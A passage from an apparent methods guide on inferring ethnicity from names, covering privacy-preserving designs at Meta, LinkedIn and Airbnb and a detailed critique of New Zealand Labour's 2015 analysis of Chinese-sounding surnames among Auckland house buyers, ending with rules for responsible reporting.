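Neither server's column reveals anything about a voter on its own. The two sums add up to 302, and the last two digits give the right answer, 2. The protection is lost if the operators pool their columns, so the servers should be run by organisations with no reason to cooperate against the voters.

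More elaborate versions can multiply as well as add, so they can calculate turnout by race when one organisation knows people's race and another knows who voted. This would be unnecessary in Ohio, where the voter file is public. A health agency that had asked people their race could match its records to the file itself and publish only totals. The method is more useful in England, where the council's record of who voted and the health service's record of ethnicity are both confidential. The two bodies would still need a legal ground, and nobody could check individual matches to see whether the software had confused two people with the same name.

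Large online platforms have gone further than election researchers to protect privacy. In 2022 Meta described a system in which a polling company asks some American Instagram users their race and splits each answer among several outside institutions, so that Meta receives only totals. This avoids guessing people's race, but those who decline to answer may differ from those who agree.

After a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta built a system that uses BISG to compare the estimated racial make-up of the people who see a housing advertisement with that of the people eligible to see it. The system adds noise to the totals before using them to adjust who sees the advertisement next. LinkedIn's researchers published a similar design in 2024 that combines BISG, a small survey of members, secure computation and noise.

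An outside contractor for Airbnb, the home rental company, sees guests' first names and photographs and judges what race others would perceive them to be, but doesn't see their bookings. Airbnb receives the judgements attached to booking figures so coarse that several guests share each combination. In its 2021 data, guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for those perceived as White. Blurring the data too much would have hidden this small gap.

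These designs mostly protect people from a leak or a curious employee. The company itself can still infer ethnicity with BISG, because it has everyone's name and location. For a turnout study, secure computation is worth the trouble only when it gives the researcher something better than a prediction, such as people's own answers.

### The British government's report on proxies

In *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* (2023), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body, considered two options for companies that want to check their systems for bias but don't know their users' ethnicity. They can use an intermediary, a trusted organisation that holds the ethnicity people report for themselves and either runs the check or controls access to the data, or they can use a proxy such as a name.

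The report saw some promise in intermediaries but found few in Britain. It was more cautious about proxies, because they can be inaccurate, intrude on people's privacy and create legal problems. It advised organisations to first establish that a proxy is better than the alternatives, then choose a method, assess its risks and design safeguards.

This advice is sensible, but it leaves open how accurate a proxy has to be, and most organisations will get stuck on that question. It also works better for companies, which can ask their customers, than for researchers who study people they never meet. An English council that runs a university's code on its own register comes close to being an intermediary, since the names never leave the council. But councils don't generally know how their voters describe their ethnicity, so the data it protected would only be predictions. To get people's own answers,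 it would have to ask a sample of voters.

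## Reporting results without claiming more than names can show

A published total can harm people even if the records behind it are stored securely. In July 2015 New Zealand's Labour Party, then in opposition, released a percentage about house buyers in Auckland, the country's largest city, and used it to make a claim about foreign investors. The percentage was probably about right, but the party's politicians were still answering for the claim four years later.

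### How Labour arrived at 39.5%

Someone had leaked a large Auckland estate agency's sales records to the Labour Party. Hickey's *Labour releases leaked data from Auckland real estate firm* reports that they covered nearly 4,000 properties sold between February and April 2015, about 45% of the city's sales. The records gave buyers' names but not their citizenship or where they lived.

Rob Salmond, the consultant who analysed the records for Labour, already had a way to classify the names. He told RNZ (*Consultant defends homebuyer data*, 2015) that a year earlier he had estimated the ethnicity of all 3.2 million people on the electoral roll from their first, middle and last names and their addresses. He said he had checked the estimates for about 3,500 people and 95% were correct.

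Phil Twyford explained the method in a television interview transcribed in Scoop's *Lisa Owen interviews Labour's housing spokesman Phil Twyford*. Each surname had a probability of belonging to someone of Chinese descent, about 95% for Wang and 40% for Lee. On this basis, 39.5% of the houses had gone to Chinese buyers, while Chinese people made up 9% of Auckland's population. Twyford said the gap pointed to "only one possible conclusion", a very significant presence of offshore Chinese investors. He put their share of the agency's sales at "possibly as high as 30%", roughly the difference between 39.5% and 9%.

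### Three claims in one number

Labour's argument contained three separate claims: that 39.5% of buyers had Chinese names, that about 39.5% were ethnically Chinese, and that many of them lived abroad.

| Claim | What the leaked records offer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Share of buyers with Chinese names | Buyers' names at one agency | Supported for that agency |
| Share of buyers of Chinese ethnicity | Names, plus a model of how names relate to ethnicity | Mostly supported, with an error nobody published |
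| Share of buyers living abroad | Nothing | Unsupported |

The agency may not have been typical of the city. Salmond himself found that its ethnically Chinese agents made about 71% of their sales to Chinese buyers, compared with 13% for its European agents, so the result depended heavily on who worked there. But even if every Chinese buyer in Auckland had used this agency, they would have made up 45% of 39.5%, or about 18%, of all buyers. Peter Thompson, managing director of the agency Barfoot and Thompson, thought the data looked like his firm's and put the firm's share of the market at about one sale in three. With that share, the minimum would be 13%, still above 9%.

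The step from names to ethnicity was also fairly safe. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, argued in StatsChat's *What's in a name?* (2015) that carefully used surnames should give an accurate overall share, because nearly everyone called Xu is Chinese, nearly everyone called Smith is not, and people called Lee divide fairly predictably. If only 9% of the buyers had really been Chinese, the method would have had to label a third of the non-Chinese buyers as Chinese to reach 39.5%. It more likely undercounted Chinese buyers. Suppose that 40% of Aucklanders named Lee are Chinese. If about 40% of buyers really were Chinese, then around 80% of the buyers named Lee would be Chinese, and a 40% weight would count only about half of them.

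The 95% accuracy figure is much weaker support than it sounds, because a method that labelled nobody Chinese would be right for 91% of Aucklanders. The method made 175 mistakes among the 3,500 people in Salmond's check. If those people resembled the city's population, about 315 of them were Chinese. The mistakes could have been spread evenly, or they could have included more than half of the Chinese people. Salmond had also checked a version that used full names and addresses, but for the buyers, he wrote, "all we have is their last name."

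Even a perfect score would not have supported the third claim. The people used to check the method came from New Zealand's electoral roll, which lists citizens and permanent residents, so few if any of them can have been foreign investors. The check did not test whether the method could tell a Wang in Auckland from a Wang in Shanghai, and the method could not do that however accurately it inferred ethnicity.

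### Could local buyers explain the gap?

The data journalist Keith Ng criticized the subtraction in *Twyford's offshore buyer claims made up* (2015). He pointed out that if the 39.5% held across the city, Chinese buyers had bought about 3,500 houses, and Auckland had about 126,000 Chinese residents. Lumley made a similar point with a single surname, noting that the buyers named Wang amounted to less than 4% of the Auckland residents named Wang.

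These comparisons show that local people could have bought all the houses, but not that this was likely. Ng's figures imply 2.8 purchases for every 100 Chinese Aucklanders in three months, more than four times the citywide rate of about 0.6. To explain the difference, Lumley suggested that recent migrants need somewhere to live, that some Chinese New Zealanders may prefer property to other investments, and that some may save more. He guessed that all of this was true and that there were also foreign investors, but said that the data could not show how many.

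Salmond answered the critics in *House-buying patterns in Auckland*. He agreed that the records did not prove where any buyer lived, but argued that policy debates rarely have proof and that the evidence made large-scale offshore investment likely. Chinese people were only 5% of Auckland's high earners, yet they had bought over 49% of the houses that sold for more than $1 million. He reasoned that if immigration explained this, the city's Indian population should show the same pattern, because it was similar in size and growing even faster. Indian buyers had bought 8.6% of the houses, close to their 8% share of the population.

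The Indian comparison is the best evidence on Labour's side, and made it reasonable to suspect that some of the buyers lived abroad. But two migrant groups of similar size can differ in wealth. Ng noted that New Zealand's immigration rules favoured people with money, so a Chinese migrant could afford a house without a high local income. Lumley also found that people with Korean and Indian names were more likely to be buying than selling, by about the same ratio as people with Chinese names, which is consistent with newcomers settling in.

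Salmond compared his analysis to an opinion poll, which also proves nothing about individuals. The comparison fails because pollsters ask people the question they are studying, but nobody had asked these buyers where they lived.

Even if Salmond was right about the direction, any estimate of the offshore share depends on an assumption about how often local Chinese people buy houses. Twyford's 30% is right only if they buy exactly in proportion to their share of the population.

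| Purchases by Chinese Aucklanders, relative to their share of the population | Their share of the agency's sales | Share left for buyers abroad |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 9% | 30.5% |
| Twice as high | 18% | 21.5% |
| Three times as high | 27% | 12.5% |
| Four times as high | 36% | 3.5% |

The leaked records fit every row of this table equally well.

### What the official figures showed

From October 2015 most people buying property in New Zealand had to state where they were resident for tax. The first published figures covered January to March 2016. In Auckland, 474 of 11,955 property transfers, or 4%, involved a buyer with an overseas tax residence, according to Landlords.co.nz's *Foreign buyer numbers revealed* (2016). The NZ Herald reported that 276 of those, or 2.3% of all transfers, involved tax residents of China. The results were similar a year later. In April to June 2017, 5%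 of Auckland transfers involved an overseas tax resident and 2.5% a tax resident of China, according to *Property transfers and tax residency* (2017) by the government's land agency, Land Information New Zealand (LINZ).

As officials stressed, these figures don't measure foreign ownership. A New Zealander who lives in London and buys a flat in Auckland counts as an overseas tax resident. The Morgan Foundation pointed out the opposite problem, that recent migrants on student or work visas can count as New Zealand tax residents although many people would call them foreign buyers. Tax residence also doesn't reveal who owns a company, and in 20% of Auckland transfers in the 2017 figures, every buyer was a company or other business entity. Nearly all of those buyers gave a New Zealand tax residence. The totals also include transfers without a sale, such as a change of trustee, which make the overseas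 share look smaller.

Twyford called the 2016 data "effectively useless" because the market had been in a lull and exemptions had removed 45% of Auckland sales from the data. Analysts blamed the lull on the new registration rule and a Chinese crackdown on illegal money transfers. The lull is a fair objection, since nobody can now collect the same data for early 2015. The exemptions matter less, because many were for people buying their main home, who had to live there and couldn't be an "offshore person". Leaving out all the exempt transfers raises the Chinese share only to about 4%.

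A deliberately extreme calculation with the 2017 figures gives a similar answer. Counting every corporate buyer as foreign, along with every transfer in which no buyer was a citizen or resident, gives a foreign share of 25%. That share includes buyers from all countries, but it is still below the 30% that Twyford had suggested for Chinese investors alone.

Labour did not accept the official numbers. *House sale stats continue to mislead on foreign buyers, says Labour* (Smellie, 2016) reported that the party's leader, Andrew Little, put the true figure for foreign buyers at 13%. *'Foreign' buyers* (Lumley, 2018) reported that two years later the bank ASB gave a range of 3% to 13% and guessed that the truth was near the bottom. It added that even the 3% included people on work visas buying a home to live in.

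The tax figures also give a rough idea of how poorly ethnicity works as a proxy for living abroad. If the buyers of early 2015 resembled those of early 2016 and the agency was typical, only about 6% of the buyers with Chinese names were tax residents of China. The figure rises to 13% if the Chinese share of the market was 18%, the lowest possible. The proxy also misses many overseas buyers. Of the 474 overseas transfers in 2016, 198 did not go to Chinese tax residents, and the largest group among them was Australian. Lumley had predicted both errors, complaining that a measure of foreign ownership that included his next-door neighbours and left out the film director James Cameron was wrong in a way with "a long and reprehensible political history."

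### The people behind the names

Labour's analysis gave Henry Ling, an Aucklander whose surname comes from Sussex, a 78% chance of being Chinese, according to Newshub's *White Guys With 'Chinese' Names*. He said this might explain why he received political leaflets in Chinese wishing him a happy new year. David Tong, a climate campaigner of European descent, was given a 37% chance of being Chinese.

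Misclassifying Ling and Tong had little effect on the total, because a sum of probabilities allows for some people called Ling not being Chinese. Ling and Tong could also treat the mistake as a joke. The party made a more serious error when it implied that people the method had correctly identified as Chinese were foreign. A New Zealand-born journalist wrote about how this felt in NBR's *Do we dare show our yellow faces at auctions or open homes?* (2015). An Aucklander of Chinese descent, from a family of Labour supporters, told readers of The Spinoff that the claim had made them feel like an outsider in their own country, even though their surname didn't sound Chinese.

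The Race Relations Commissioner, Dame Susan Devoy, criticised Labour in front of Auckland councillors, saying it was deeply hurtful for children to hear politicians insinuate that a Chinese-sounding surname made them foreigners. Labour replied that she was "out of line and wrong", according to a news report quoted in Kiwiblog's *Devoy vs Labour* (2015). No public body seems to have gone further than her criticism or formally ruled on the analysis. Some members left the party, including Phil Quin, whose resignation letter called the analysis racial profiling (quoted in The Standard's *Phil Quin resigns from Labour*).

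There is some evidence that the story changed opinions. The Asia New Zealand Foundation, which surveys attitudes to Asia, concluded that media coverage in 2015 had contributed to more New Zealanders blaming buyers from Asia. Its finding is about the whole year's coverage, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from Labour.

Labour came closest to an apology two years later, when its new leader, Jacinda Ardern, was asked on the radio whether the analysis was racist. She said it wasn't, then added, "If anyone felt that it was, then of course we would apologise". Keall (2017), in *With one eye on NZ First voters, Ardern avoids apology*, noted that people had plainly felt it was. In 2019 an opposition politician, Judith Collins, was still using the episode against the government, and a Labour minister replied that people had moved on (Newshub, *Chinese haven't forgotten 'Chinese-sounding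 names' insult*, 2019).

### Rules for reporting

Researchers should name groups the way their method defines them. Salmond's method found buyers whose surnames suggested Chinese descent. That phrase is clumsy, but "Chinese buyers" can mean people of Chinese descent or citizens of China, and Labour's argument depended on readers treating the two as the same. Twyford himself switched between the two meanings in a single television answer. Researchers studying turnout should likewise write "voters we estimate to be Black" and explain what the estimate is based on.

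A report should give error rates for each group next to its result. Labour also broke this rule, giving a single figure of 95% for everyone. Readers needed the recall and false-positive rate for Chinese people, measured with the same inputs that Salmond used on the buyers.

Labour's most serious breach was of the rule against using ethnicity as a proxy for nationality or opinion. A simple check is whether the data include a record of what the headline is about. A report on voters that mentions citizenship needs evidence of citizenship other than surnames. Claims about views also need their own evidence. Members of one ethnic group often disagree, so a count of voters with Asian surnames is a poor guide to what those voters want.

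Published results also shouldn't identify individuals. Labour technically followed this rule, because it didn't publish a list of buyers. But the television programme showed the 20 most common surnames among the buyers, and by Twyford's count all but one were Chinese. Anyone with one of those names could feel accused. The list was also misleading. A few surnames cover a large share of Chinese people, while European buyers have thousands of different ones, so Chinese names could fill nearly the whole list even if most of the buyers weren't Chinese. Researchers should leave such lists out.

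The last rule is to consider how a headline will treat the group before releasing anything. Salmond told RNZ that everyone agreed the data did not show whether a buyer was local or offshore, but Twyford's talk of a "tsunami" of Chinese money in the same television interview overshadowed that point. Hickey did better by putting "not clear if residents or not" in his headline, and his publisher closed the comments on the story because of the risk of racist remarks. It also helps to show a draft to people from the group concerned. weka (2017), a political blogger, recounts a talk in which Harkanwal Singh, a former data journalist at the Herald, described the difficulty of handling the story in a mostly white team with only one Asian member.

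Following these rules can leave a researcher with nothing worth publishing. Without the claim about foreigners, Labour's finding was that about 40% of one agency's buyers probably had Chinese ancestry, which has no bearing on whether foreign money was raising house prices. Twyford's argument that the government had failed to collect data on foreign buyers was a good one, and it didn't need anyone's name. He said he had been making it for three years and that the leaked records were all an opposition party could get. That explains why Labour wanted to use them, but they still couldn't answer its question.
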